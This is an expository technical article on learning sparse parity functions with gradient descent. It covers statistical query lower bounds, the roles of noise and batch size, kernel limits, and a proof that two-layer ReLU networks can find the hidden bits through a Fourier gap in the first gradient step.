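# Learning sparse parities with gradient descent and hidden progress during training

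## The sparse parity problem

A parity is a function of a string of bits whose value depends only on whether an even or an odd number of certain bits are 1. It is sparse when those bits are few compared with the length of the string. The learning problem is to find which bits matter from random strings and the correct answer for each. Theoretical computer scientists have studied it for decades because a small number of examples is enough to determine the answer, yet nobody knows a fast way to find it once some of the labels are wrong. More recently it has become a test case for neural networks. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on the problem and saw error stay flat for a long time and then fall suddenly to zero, a pattern that resembles the abrupt gains researchers report in much larger models.

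### Definition and a worked case

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the task using a panel of n switches and a light bulb. Flipping any one of k particular switches toggles the bulb, and the other n − k do nothing. Someone sets all the switches at random, records their positions and whether the bulb is on, and repeats this m times. The task is to identify the k switches that control the bulb from that record. Someone at the panel could do this in n flips by trying each switch in turn, but the learner has only the record.

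In symbols, an input x consists of n bits, each +1 or −1 with equal chance and independent of the rest. A hidden set S contains the k positions that matter, the relevant bits, and the label is their product:

y = χ_S(x) = the product of x_i over all i in S.

Each −1 among the relevant bits flips the sign of y, so y is +1 when the number of these −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. With bits written as 0 and 1, this is the exclusive-or, or the sum modulo 2. The (n, k)-parity problem is to find S from labelled examples, where S is drawn at random from all sets of size k.

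For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 · 49 · 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 19,600, or a little over 14, bits of information. Each label provides at most one bit, so a learner needs at least about 14 examples. Twenty are nearly always enough. A wrong set predicts the label of a random example correctly with probability 1/2, so it matches all 20 labels with probability 1/2^20, and the expected number of wrong sets that do so is 19,599 / 2^20, about 0.02. In general, the number of examples needed grows only like k log n. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets, and 90 examples are enough to identify the right one.

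### Why a nearly correct guess scores no better than a bad one

The "exactly half" in that calculation holds however close the wrong set comes to the right one. Suppose S = {1, 2, 3} and a learner guesses {1, 2, 4}. Both products contain x₁x₂, so call that common factor c. The label is c·x₃ and the guess is c·x₄, and the four equally likely settings of x₃ and x₄ give:

| x₃ | x₄ | label | guess | match? |
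|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | c | c | yes |
| +1 | −1 | c | −c | no |
| −1 | +1 | −c | c | no |
| −1 | −1 | −c | −c | yes |

Two matches in four is 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. The guess {7, 8, 9}, which has no correct positions, also scores 50%, and so does {1, 2}, which is missing only one position. This happens because the product of two parities is itself a parity, over the positions that belong to exactly one of the two sets. If the sets differ at all, at least one random bit remains in the product, so its average is zero and the two parities are orthogonal. A learner that scores candidate sets by their accuracy therefore can't tell which parts of a wrong guess to keep.

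The argument depends on uniform, independent inputs. If x₃ and x₄ tended to agree, the guess {1, 2, 4} would beat chance, and the learner could approach S one bit at a time.

Orthogonality also supplies a way of describing any function on bit strings. The Fourier coefficient of a function f at a set S, written f̂(S), is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs, in other words the correlation of f with that one parity. There are 2^n parities, counting the constant function 1 as the parity of the empty set, and every function is a unique weighted sum of them with its Fourier coefficients as the weights. The majority vote of three bits, for example, equals

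½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

so its coefficients are ½ on each single bit, −½ on the triple and zero on everything else. A parity has one nonzero coefficient, of size 1, on S itself. Its correlation with any single bit or any pair is zero (for k = 3), which is why Edelman and colleagues compare the data to random noise until the learner has identified the whole interaction.

A learner estimates a coefficient by averaging over its examples. With m examples, the random error of this average is around 1/√m, so detecting a correlation of size τ takes on the order of 1/τ² examples.

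### Search, elimination and label noise

The simplest algorithm checks every subset of k bits against the examples, discarding each at its first mismatch. It needs few examples, but its work grows with the number of subsets, which is roughly n^k / k! for small k. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 subsets, which a laptop can check almost instantly. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, a machine checking a billion subsets per second would need about eight million years.

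A known trick halves the exponent. If S splits into halves A and B, then y·χ_A(x) = χ_B(x) on every example. The solver can therefore list all sets of size k/2, record each set's signs across the examples, and look for two records that match after one is multiplied by the labels. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, this leaves about 8 × 10^12 half-sets, a heavy but possible computation. Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015), in *On learning k-parities with and without noise*, gave this running time as the fastest known for a learner with only about k log n noiseless examples.

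Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, does not use sparsity. Write the bits as 0 and 1, and let z be the unknown string with a 1 at each position in S. Each example then gives one linear equation in the n unknowns of z, with arithmetic modulo 2. Slightly more than n random examples almost always determine z, and the solver adds equations to one another until each equation contains a single unknown. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the computation for m equations in n unknowns as on the order of m·n² operations, which is about n³ here. For n = 1,000 that is a billion operations, whatever k is. The method uses about 1,000 examples, although 90 would determine the answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any polynomial-time method can succeed with a number of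 examples polynomial in k log n, so some gap between the examples needed and the computation needed remains even with perfect labels.

Gaussian elimination fails when labels are noisy, because it adds examples together and their errors compound. If each label is flipped independently with probability p, the sum of j labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^j, as Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) showed in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. With 50 unknowns, a typical solved equation combines about 25 of the original ones, so at p = 0.1 its label is correct 50.2% of the time.

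One can still draw n examples, hope that none has a wrong label, solve for the parity, test the answer on further data, and start again if it fails. Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, put the running time at about e^(pn). At p = 0.1, a draw has no wrong labels about once in 190 attempts for n = 50, which is manageable, but less than once in 10^45 for n = 1,000.

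Trying every subset copes with noise much better, because the solver can keep whichever set agrees with the most labels. A wrong set ties or beats the right one with probability at most (½ + √(p(1−p)))^m, which at p = 0.1 is 0.8^m. For n = 50 and k = 3, the solver now needs about 62 examples, roughly three times the 20 it needed with clean labels. Noise also removes the algebraic shortcut, which leaves the learner with something close to search.

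Several groups have improved on plain search while keeping its basic form. Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen (2015), in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations*, extended the halving trick to noisy labels. With noise, the records of the two halves of S no longer coincide, but they remain unusually correlated, and fast matrix multiplication can find the correlated pair without comparing all pairs. The algorithm takes time about n^(0.8k) and, at a fixed noise rate, still needs a number of examples proportional to k log n. Chen and colleagues combined search with elimination for low noise. Their algorithm picks a random subset of the positions, assumes it contains all of S, and runs elimination on those positions alone, which requires far fewer clean labels. Its time is about (pn/k)^k, up to a constant factor in the base, and it outperforms the earlier algorithms when p lies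 between k/n and √(k/n).

In both results k stays in the exponent. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm for noisy sparse parities has an exponent that grows more slowly than k, even with unlimited examples. Researchers therefore conjecture that the problem needs time n^(ck) for some constant c > 0. Lower bounds have been proved only for restricted kinds of learner, such as statistical query learners, which see only averages over the data. For these learners the bound is on the order of n^k.

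Barak and colleagues trace the conjecture to Michael Alekhnovich in 2003 and point to cryptographic schemes that rely on it. However, the usual assumption in cryptography concerns a closely related problem, noisy k-XOR, also known as sparse learning parity with noise. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) describes this problem, in which each example involves only k bits while the hidden string may have ones anywhere. Public-key encryption schemes and pseudorandom generators rely on its difficulty. Mao counts the version with a sparse hidden set among the easier variants of the general noisy problem, so a fast algorithm for that version would not automatically break those schemes.

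The noisy parity problem is relevant to neural networks even when the training labels are clean. Gaussian elimination makes noiseless parities easy to learn, but ordinary network training works from averages over examples and in practice cannot use this method. Barak and colleagues found that their networks still learned when a constant fraction of the labels was wrong, as expected of a method that does not rely on elimination.

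### Networks, loss and gradient descent

Most of the theory concerns two-layer networks. Such a network passes the n input bits to r neurons, where r is the width. Neuron i has one weight for each input bit, collected in a list w_i, and an offset b_i. It computes the weighted sum w_i·x + b_i and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to it, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second set of weights u_i combines the neurons into the output:

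f(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + u_rσ(w_r·x + b_r).

The predicted label is the sign of f(x). With n = 50 and r = 100, f has 5,200 trainable parameters, all initialized randomly.

The loss measures how far the output is from the label. The square loss is (f(x) − y)². The hinge loss is 1 − y·f(x), or zero where that would be negative, so it vanishes once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The error is simply the share of inputs with the wrong predicted sign, and 50% is chance level. For the square loss, orthogonality gives an exact formula for the average over all inputs:

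average loss = 1 + (average of f(x)²) − 2·f̂(S).

Only the Fourier coefficient on the full set S can lower the loss, and any other component of the output raises it. If S contains three bits, a network whose weights already favour two of them has no lower loss until its output begins to correlate with the product of all three.

The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Each step of gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets that distance. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a batch of B examples to estimate the population gradient, the average over all possible inputs. The estimate has random error of around 1/√B, like any average of B terms. The convergence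 time is the number of steps until the network predicts the parity correctly.

In online training, each step uses B fresh examples, so T steps use T·B examples and there is no fixed training set to memorize. In offline training, the network passes repeatedly over the same m examples. A wide enough network can then fit every training label without finding S, and only testing it on new inputs shows whether it has found S.

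Notation varies between authors. Some write d for n, and many use η for the flip probability, a letter that others keep for the learning rate. One consistent set of symbols is:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of input bits |
| k | number of relevant bits |
| S | the hidden set of k relevant positions |
| m | number of distinct training examples in offline training |
| r | width: number of neurons in the hidden layer |
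| B | batch size: examples per training step |
| T | number of training steps |
| τ | tolerance: the largest error in an average that a learner receives |
| s | number of nonzero (or large) starting weights per neuron |
| p | probability that noise flips a label |

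## Proofs that the problem is hard for gradient-based learners

The n^k lower bound for learners that use only averages over the data is proved unconditionally. It applies to gradient descent when the errors in the gradients are large enough. Ordinary training may not meet this condition, which limits what the proofs imply about real networks.

### The statistical query model

Michael Kearns described the statistical query (SQ) model in a 1998 journal article on learning from noisy data. A query is a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. The learner submits the query with a tolerance τ, and an oracle returns some number within τ of the average of φ over all inputs. A proof may assume that the oracle returns the least helpful number in that range. The learner can base each query on earlier answers, and finally outputs a predictor. With real data, averaging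 φ over about 1/τ² examples can replace the oracle, so a small tolerance corresponds to a large sample.

Such learners cope well with wrong labels. If each label is wrong with probability p, the average of y·g(x) is multiplied by 1 − 2p for any function g, and the learner can divide that factor out.

*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) defines an efficient SQ learner in the usual way, as one that makes a number of queries polynomial in n, with a tolerance no smaller than one over a polynomial in n. By this definition, (n, k)-parities are easy for any fixed k, because n^k is a polynomial in n, and become hard only when k grows with n. The definition is coarse, since a learner that makes n^10 queries still counts as efficient.

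### Why one query excludes few parities

Because the label is always +1 or −1, any query splits into a part without the label and a part that multiplies it:

φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·g(x),

where a(x) is half the sum of φ(x, 1) and φ(x, −1), and g(x) is half their difference. If the hidden set is S, the average of y·g(x) is the Fourier coefficient ĝ(S). The correct answer to the query is therefore the average of a(x), which anyone can compute without data, plus ĝ(S).

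By Parseval's identity, the squared Fourier coefficients of g add up to the average of g(x)², which is at most 1. So fewer than 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient larger than τ in absolute value. For every other set, the oracle may return the average of a(x) alone, which is the exact answer when the label is a coin flip independent of the input.

Now suppose the oracle gives the coin-flip answer every time. The learner's queries then follow a fixed sequence that does not depend on S. After T queries, fewer than T/τ² sets are inconsistent with the answers. If two or more sets remain, the learner cannot know which of them produced the labels. A learner that always succeeds therefore needs

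T/τ² ≥ about (n choose k), which is roughly n^k / k!.

For n = 50 and k = 3, a query with tolerance 0.1 excludes fewer than 100 of the 19,600 candidate sets, so the learner needs at least 196 queries. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, the minimum is about 2.6 × 10^21. Exhaustive search comes within a constant factor of the bound. It queries y·χ_A(x) for each candidate set A, and the correct answer is 1 for the hidden set and 0 for all others, so any tolerance below ½ suffices. For n = 50 and k = 3, this takes up to 19,600 queries, and the bound at τ = ½ is 4,900.

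Requiring only 60% accuracy makes the problem barely easier. A predictor with 60% accuracy has a correlation of 0.2 with the label, and by the same identity no function has a correlation that large with more than 25 parities. If a learner has received only coin-flip answers, its predictor does not depend on which of the remaining sets is S, so it can reach 60% accuracy on at most 25 of them.

Avrim Blum and colleagues proved a version for parities of any size in 1994. As *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024) quotes it, this version requires on the order of 2^n·τ² queries. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) applies another form to sparse parities, which requires either the number of queries T or 1/τ to be at least half the cube root of (n choose k). This form follows from the inequality above, because if T and 1/τ were both below the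 cube root, T/τ² would be below (n choose k).

### A gradient as a bundle of queries

For the square loss with a factor of ½, the derivative with respect to a weight θ_i on one example is

f(x)·∂f/∂θ_i − y·∂f/∂θ_i.

The first term does not involve the label. The second is a query of the kind just described, with g = ∂f/∂θ_i. Averaged over all inputs, it becomes the Fourier coefficient of that derivative at the set S. One step of gradient descent on a network with r parameters therefore uses r query answers, and T steps use rT. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) concludes more generally that hardness for statistical queries implies hardness for gradient-based algorithms, where the tolerance partly represents the sampling error of the gradient.

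The argument also limits the size of the signal. If no derivative of the network's output exceeds 1 in size, the square of the labels' contribution to a derivative, averaged over all possible hidden sets, is at most 1/(n choose k). The contribution's typical size is then at most about 0.007 for n = 50 and k = 3, and about 2 × 10^−12 for n = 1,000 and k = 10. Sampling noise falls only as 1/√B for a batch of B examples, so a batch for the larger problem would need on the order of 10^23 examples for a typical contribution to stand out from the noise.

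### The four-resource inequality

Edelman and colleagues state the bound for gradient descent in terms of what a person training a network can spend. If

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ · (n choose k),

then there is an (n, k)-parity for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights, the first T steps are statistically independent of the target. The four quantities are:

- r, here the number of trainable parameters, not the width;
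- T, the number of gradient steps;
- τ, the largest error in any entry of the gradient, which takes about 1/τ² examples to achieve, up to logarithmic factors;
- δ, the probability of succeeding by luck.

The theorem assumes that an adversary may shift every derivative by up to τ at each step. It also assumes that the network's derivatives do not exceed 1 and that the loss depends on the label in the same simple way as the square loss.

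The proof compares the real run with a hypothetical one in which every label is zero, so its path through weight space does not depend on S. At each point on this path, the labels of a real parity would add one Fourier coefficient to each derivative, and the square of that coefficient averages at most 1/(n choose k) over all S. Summed over r derivatives and T steps, the average is at most rT/(n choose k), which the assumption makes no larger than δτ²/2. At least one S has a sum no larger than this average. For that S, the labels' contribution very probably stays within the tolerance at every step, so the adversary can cancel it and keep the real run on the label-free path. The ½ is best read as an order of magnitude, because the proof reserves half the tolerance for sampling error and, with the constants as printed, the chance of failure is closer to 2δ than δ.

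Symmetry largely rules out the possibility that a hardness guarantee about "some parity" covers only cases that nobody meets. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that independent random starting weights favour no input position over another, so failure on a randomly chosen parity implies failure on any typical fixed one. For a fully connected network, all parities on sets of the same size k are equally hard.

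How much the inequality rules out depends heavily on the problem size. The table assumes a two-layer network of width 100, τ = 0.1 (about 100 examples per step) and δ = ½.

| n | k | possible sets | parameters | steps ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 5,200 | none |
| 50 | 6 | 15,890,700 | 5,200 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 166,167,000 | 100,200 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 100,200 | 6.6 × 10^15 |

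In the first row, one neuron with 52 parameters gives rT/(τ²δ) = 1,040,000 after a single step, well above the threshold of 9,800. At this tolerance, the inequality therefore doesn't constrain the small problems that are easiest to run on a laptop, but it requires an enormous rT for n = 1,000 and k = 10. The proof also allows each derivative to exclude a different group of parities. When these groups overlap, the rT needed is larger than the inequality requires.

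The lower bound allows one resource to replace another. It does not rule out learning with about n^k parameters, about n^k examples, or a mixture such as n^(k/2) of each. Edelman and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can succeed with several mixtures of width and sample size.

The adversary is the least realistic part of the theorem, since rounding and sampling errors do not conspire against the learner. Abbe and Sandon replace it with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, added to the weights at each step. For batches of B fresh examples, their bound for random k-bit parities becomes

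accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ) · (1/B + 1/(n choose k))^(1/4).

J, called the junk flow, is the total size of the gradient steps in a run on coin-flip labels, so it does not depend on the target. For n = 1,000, k = 10 and exact averages over all inputs, the last factor is about 1.4 × 10^−6. With a batch of 10,000 it is 0.1, so the bound is much weaker.

### Fixed features and kernels

A different argument covers networks whose hidden layer does not change, and it needs no assumption about noise. Suppose the predictor is a weighted sum of N features, each a function of the input chosen before any label arrives. The parities of size k are mutually orthogonal, while N features span a space of at most N dimensions. Add up, over all (n choose k) parities, the fraction of each that the features can reproduce, and the total is at most N. The smallest possible squared error, averaged over parities, is therefore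 at least

1 − N/(n choose k),

on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

For n = 50 and k = 3, a layer of 100 frozen neurons cannot bring the average error below 0.995. Training all 5,200 parameters of the width-100 network still leaves the average error above about 0.73 if the weights stay close to where they started. The output is then approximately linear in the changes to the weights, so the network behaves like a fixed-feature predictor whose features are the output's 5,200 derivatives with respect to the parameters at the start of training. A network of this width that learns the parity must therefore move its weights far enough to change its features.

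Greater width alone does not remove the problem. As width grows in this regime, training approaches a kernel method, the neural tangent kernel, which may use infinitely many features. But a kernel predictor is a weighted sum of m functions, one for each training input, that do not depend on the labels, so the same counting argument applies with m in place of N. For n = 50 and k = 3, an average error of 0.1 requires at least 17,640 examples, although about 20 are enough to determine the answer. Edelman and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Kamath, Montasser and Srebro for the general result that any fixed kernel needs on the order of n^k examples.

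That result concerns squared error, which can be almost 1 even for a predictor that has the right sign on every input, if its outputs are small enough. According to *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020), proving a comparably strong bound on the share of wrong signs for any explicit class of functions would be a major result in complexity theory, because it would imply large lower bounds on the size of two-layer circuits of threshold gates. The best known bound for these circuits is only about n^1.5.

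### Where the query bound does not apply

The SQ bound depends on averaging over examples, so it may not apply to a learner that can recover individual ones. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD with one example per step can simulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. They design a nonstandard network whose architecture and starting weights make the updates carry out the steps of the chosen algorithm. The design does not depend on the hidden set. This network learns random parities of any size almost perfectly in a polynomial number of steps, and the general construction still works with a small amount of noise.

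Gradient descent fails on parities when each update uses the exact average gradient over all inputs instead of the gradient from a single example. With Gaussian noise of variance 2^(−n/10) in its updates, a network of polynomial size cannot beat chance by more than 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. Noise that small on the labels would be harmless, since it could be rounded away before Gaussian elimination. Abbe and Sandon conclude that the failure comes from gradient descent itself, because averaging mixes together the information in separate examples. Single-example training, which can otherwise learn parities, also fails if weights are stored in about log n bits and each step updates far fewer than n/log n of them.

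Practical training uses batches between these extremes. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, tied the outcome to the batch size B and the precision ρ, the spacing to which the training procedure rounds each derivative:

- If Bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitably built network can imitate any learner that works from examples.
- If Bρ² is well above log n, SGD can do no more than an SQ learner.
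- Between these conditions the answer is open.

The first result depends on extracting single examples from batch averages. If every example contributes 0 or 1 to a derivative, the average over a batch of B examples is a multiple of 1/B, so fine enough precision reveals exactly how many examples contributed 1. The procedure uses this to count how many examples in a batch begin with a given string of bits, lengthens the string at random in proportion to those counts, and draws a new batch. Once only one example in a batch matches the string, the other averages on that batch give its remaining bits. Recovering each example takes on the order of n batches. The network can then run Gaussian elimination on the recovered examples.

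With eight bits of precision, ρ = 1/256, so batches smaller than 32 meet the first condition, while the SQ limit applies only to batches larger than 65,536 times a logarithmic factor. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative rounding error is about 6 × 10^−8, so a batch would need more than 10^14 examples for the SQ limit to apply. The theorem that equates SGD with SQ learning therefore does not cover most real training runs, although there is no evidence that ordinary networks extract examples in this way.

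Abbe and colleagues show that gradient descent on a fixed set of m examples can also imitate any learner that uses m examples, provided the network is specially built and gradient errors are below 1/(8m). For m = 1,000, that is 0.000125. Edelman and colleagues' inequality also covers repeated passes over fixed data, but it assumes errors of about 1/√m, or 0.03 here, which are too large for the imitation to work. The two results therefore do not conflict.

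Changing the loss function makes some problems easier, but not parities. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) shows that gradients of the square loss are only as powerful as correlational queries, which have the form y·g(x), while gradients of the absolute error |f(x) − y| are as powerful as general statistical queries. For real-valued labels the difference can be large. The paper describes a problem with P relevant coordinates whose complexity grows like n for general queries and like n^(P−1) for correlational ones. Lower bounds proved only for correlational queries can therefore fail for gradient descent with another loss. With labels of +1 and −1, the two kinds of query are equally powerful, as the split into a(x) and y·g(x) suggests, so the exponent for parities stays at k whatever the loss.

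### A landscape without bad minima

None of these bounds identifies an obstacle in the loss itself. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, found a model class in which the difficulty does not come from training getting stuck in local minima, points where every small change of the weights raises the loss although better solutions exist elsewhere.

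Their models are tree tensor networks. Each node of a tree combines the vectors from the nodes below it by a map that is linear in each vector separately, and passes the result upwards. With vectors of length two, such a tree can compute the parity of all n bits by taking the exclusive-or at every node. A point has minimum norm if its weights have the smallest possible sum of squares among all settings that compute the same function. For such a tree, the square loss over all inputs has no bad local minima of minimum norm. Training by infinitesimally small gradient steps from a minimum-norm point passes only through minimum-norm points. From any other point whose loss is not already minimal, there is a continuous path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

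The difficulty appears at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. Furman and colleagues study the saddle where every entry of every node is ½. They describe this network as having "halfway" learned the target, though it gives both answers equal weight on every input. Each of the n/2 lowest nodes reads two bits, and the output can correlate with the full parity only after all of these nodes have changed, so the gain is a product of many small changes. Within a small distance d of the saddle, the loss falls by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1). For n = 64 and d = 0.1, that is 10^−33 times the constant.

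The flat saddle plausibly explains slow training, but Furman and colleagues do not prove how long gradient descent takes to leave it. Their hardness theorem is Kearns's, and it covers the whole class of parities over unknown subsets of the bits. When k = n there is only one possible subset, so the counting argument gives no lower bound, and a designer could build the answer into the starting weights. The absence of bad minima also requires a target that the tree can represent exactly, and Furman and colleagues show that bad minima can return when their assumptions are relaxed.

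### What the bounds imply for a standard run

The lower bounds assume more error than training a standard network need involve, and the universality results assume a specially built network. Neither covers a network with random initial weights and an ordinary architecture, trained in ordinary arithmetic. Abbe and Sandon conjecture a condition under which polynomially many steps of gradient descent or SGD fail on such a network, even without added noise. The condition is that the squared correlation between the target and the network's output at initialization, averaged over the random weights, falls faster than any power of 1/n.

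The proofs also reveal little about the course of training. Below the threshold, the adversary keeps the weights independent of the target, so accuracy stays at chance. Above it, the inequality does not guarantee success or predict how suddenly the error will fall.

Real sampling noise is random, so during the flat stretch, a contribution from the labels that is too small to detect in any one batch can still build up in the weights over many steps. The adversary in the proof would cancel it at every step. If the weights barely move over 400 batches of 25 examples, the sum of those updates is about as informative as one update on 10,000 examples. T/τ² is 10,000 in both cases, so the inequality is unaffected.

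## Proofs that gradient descent can find the hidden bits

The lower bounds show where gradient descent must fail, but not that any ordinary network succeeds given enough resources. Barak and colleagues prove such a result for two-layer networks. Their proof uses the fact that, at the first training step, the entries of the population gradient are larger on the relevant bits than on the irrelevant ones. The difference is small, but a large enough batch makes it detectable, which is enough to identify all the hidden bits.

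### One neuron with equal weights

A single ReLU neuron with no offset starts with all n weights equal to 1, where n is odd so that the bits never sum to zero. Its output f(x) is the sum of the bits when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The loss is the correlation loss, −y·f(x), which falls as the output agrees more with the label y. One ReLU neuron cannot compute a parity, but its gradient is enough to identify S.

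When the bits sum to a positive number, the output changes with weight w_i at rate x_i. Otherwise it does not change at all. The gradient entry for w_i is therefore

g_i = −(average of y·x_i·h(x)),

where h(x) is 1 if x₁ + … + x_n > 0 and 0 otherwise. The label y is the product of the relevant bits. If bit i is relevant, x_i appears twice in y·x_i and cancels, because x_i² = 1. If bit i is irrelevant, it joins the product as an extra factor. Each gradient entry is thus, apart from its sign, a Fourier coefficient of h:

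- for a relevant bit, the coefficient on S without i, a set of k − 1 bits;
- for an irrelevant bit, the coefficient on S together with i, a set of k + 1 bits.

The function h equals ½ + ½·Maj(x), where Maj is the majority vote of the n bits. The constant ½ affects only the coefficient on the empty set, so for k ≥ 2 each gradient entry is half a Fourier coefficient of majority. Since majority doesn't depend on the order of the bits, its coefficient on a set depends only on the set's size. The gradient entries therefore take only two values, one for the relevant bits and one for the irrelevant bits.

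For n = 5 and k = 2, majority has coefficient 3/8 on each single bit and −1/8 on each triple. The gradient is −3/16 on the two relevant bits and +1/16 on the other three, so one step of gradient descent raises the two relevant weights and lowers the rest.

### The Fourier gap

The relevant entries are larger because majority's squared coefficients, which add up to 1, are spread over far more sets at higher orders. For n = 51, the 51 single bits account for 64% of the total, the 20,825 triples for 11%, and the 2,349,060 sets of five for 5%. For fixed j, the squared coefficient on one set of j bits is on the order of 1/n^j, so the coefficient is on the order of n^(−j/2). The set has j = k − 1 bits for a relevant entry and j = k + 1 for an irrelevant one, so the relevant entry is larger by a factor of exactly (n − k)/(k − 1), which is of order n for fixed k.

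Barak and colleagues say a function has a Fourier gap of γ at S if its coefficient on every set made by removing one bit from S is at least γ larger in absolute value than its coefficient on every set made by adding one bit to S. For a neuron, the relevant function is the slope of the activation, which is h for a ReLU with these starting weights.

Suppose h has a gap of γ and a learner estimates every gradient entry with an error below γ/2. Then every relevant entry is larger in absolute value than every irrelevant one, so the k largest entries identify the hidden bits. Estimating the entries this accurately takes on the order of (log n)/γ² examples, with the log n factor arising because all n estimates must be accurate at once. For majority, γ is on the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), so the learner needs on the order of n^(k−1) log n examples.

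### A worked case with 51 bits

For a set of j bits, with j odd, the size of majority's coefficient is

[((n−1)/2 choose (j−1)/2) / (n−1 choose j−1)] · (n−1 choose (n−1)/2) / 2^(n−1).

The last factor is the probability that n − 1 fair coin flips split evenly, which is 0.1123 for n = 51. For the same n, the first factor is 1 for j = 1, 25/1,225 for j = 3 and 300/230,300 for j = 5. The table shows the results for three parities. The gap is the difference between the gradient entries, so it includes the factor of one half.

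| k | majority's coefficient, relevant bit | majority's coefficient, irrelevant bit | gap in the gradient | 1/gap² | possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1123 | 0.00229 | 0.0550 | 331 | 1,275 |
| 4 | 0.00229 | 0.000146 | 0.00107 | 869,000 | 249,900 |
| 6 | 0.000146 | 0.0000163 | 0.000065 | 237 million | 18,009,460 |

For k = 2 and k = 4, 1/gap² is about 6.5 times n^(k−1). Including the constants and logarithm from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, multiplies these figures by about 74 for 99% confidence in all 51 entries. This gives about 24,000 examples for k = 2 and 64 million for k = 4.

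For k = 4 the method uses more examples than there are candidate sets, while exhaustive search would need only a few dozen, so it is a poor way to find parities. It matters because a network carries it out with nothing built in to search for a sparse set. The same rule, applied to the same starting weights, finds either two bits or four, though four take many more examples.

### Odd k and noisy labels

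When k is odd and at least 3, the neuron above has a gradient of exactly zero. Flipping every bit flips the majority, so the majority function's Fourier coefficients are zero on all sets of even size, including those of size k − 1 and k + 1.

An offset breaks the symmetry if it is large enough to change which inputs activate the neuron. The bits sum to an odd number, so an offset between −1 and 1 is too small. With an offset of −6, the neuron is active only if the bits sum to at least 7. For n = 51 and k = 3, its gradient entries are then about 0.0047 in size on relevant bits and 0.0002 on irrelevant ones. This makes 1/gap² about 49,000, which is between the values for k = 2 and k = 4. Barak and colleagues report that some variants of their experiments also failed for odd k without offsets.

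Noise that flips each label with probability p multiplies the gap, and the answer to any query of the form y·g(x), by 1 − 2p. The sampling error stays about the same, so the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)². This factor is about 1.6 at p = 0.1 and 2,500 at p = 0.49, where the 331 examples in the table become about 830,000.

### From one neuron to a trained network

The main theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with the hinge loss. Its conditions, for a target loss of ε, are:

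- k is even, and n is odd and larger than a constant times k⁴·log(nk/ε);
- the width is on the order of k·2^k·log(k/ε), which does not depend on n;
- each batch has on the order of n^k·log(n/ε) fresh examples;
- the starting weights of the hidden layer are random signs, and the learning rate and weight decay follow a prescribed schedule.

Under these conditions SGD reaches an expected loss of at most ε for every hidden set of size k.

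The proof starts with neurons arranged in pairs that have identical input weights and opposite output weights, so the network outputs zero on every input. The derivative of the hinge loss with respect to the output is then −y, and the first gradient contains only correlations with the label, as in the one-neuron case. Initializing the weights to random signs instead of equal values multiplies each gradient entry by a sign that depends on the neuron's weights, but doesn't change the entry's size.

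The first step uses a weight decay of 1, which erases the starting weights, and a learning rate large enough to bring the relevant weights to a size of 1/(2k). For n = 51 and k = 4, that rate is about 109. With an exact gradient, each neuron's four relevant weights would become 0.125 in size and its 47 irrelevant ones 0.008. A neuron whose relevant starting weights all had the same sign then approximately computes a ReLU of the sum of the relevant bits plus its offset. The parity depends only on that sum, so a weighted combination of such neurons with different offsets can reproduce it. A random neuron's relevant weights all start with the same sign with probability of order 2^(−k), so the width must grow like 2^k.

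After the first step, training freezes the hidden layer and adjusts only the output weights. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one, and a standard theorem guarantees that SGD solves it.

The proof uses a batch of n^k rather than n^(k−1) because sampling errors in the weights add up. An error smaller than the gap is enough to rank the gradient entries, but the n − k irrelevant weights all keep some sampling error, and in the neuron's output these errors add up to about √n times the error of one weight. Each entry must therefore be about √n times more precise, which takes n times as many examples. The condition on k⁴ also comes from noise in the irrelevant weights. Even with an exact gradient, these weights contribute noise of order 1/√n, and about k neurons with output weights of order k can multiply it by k².

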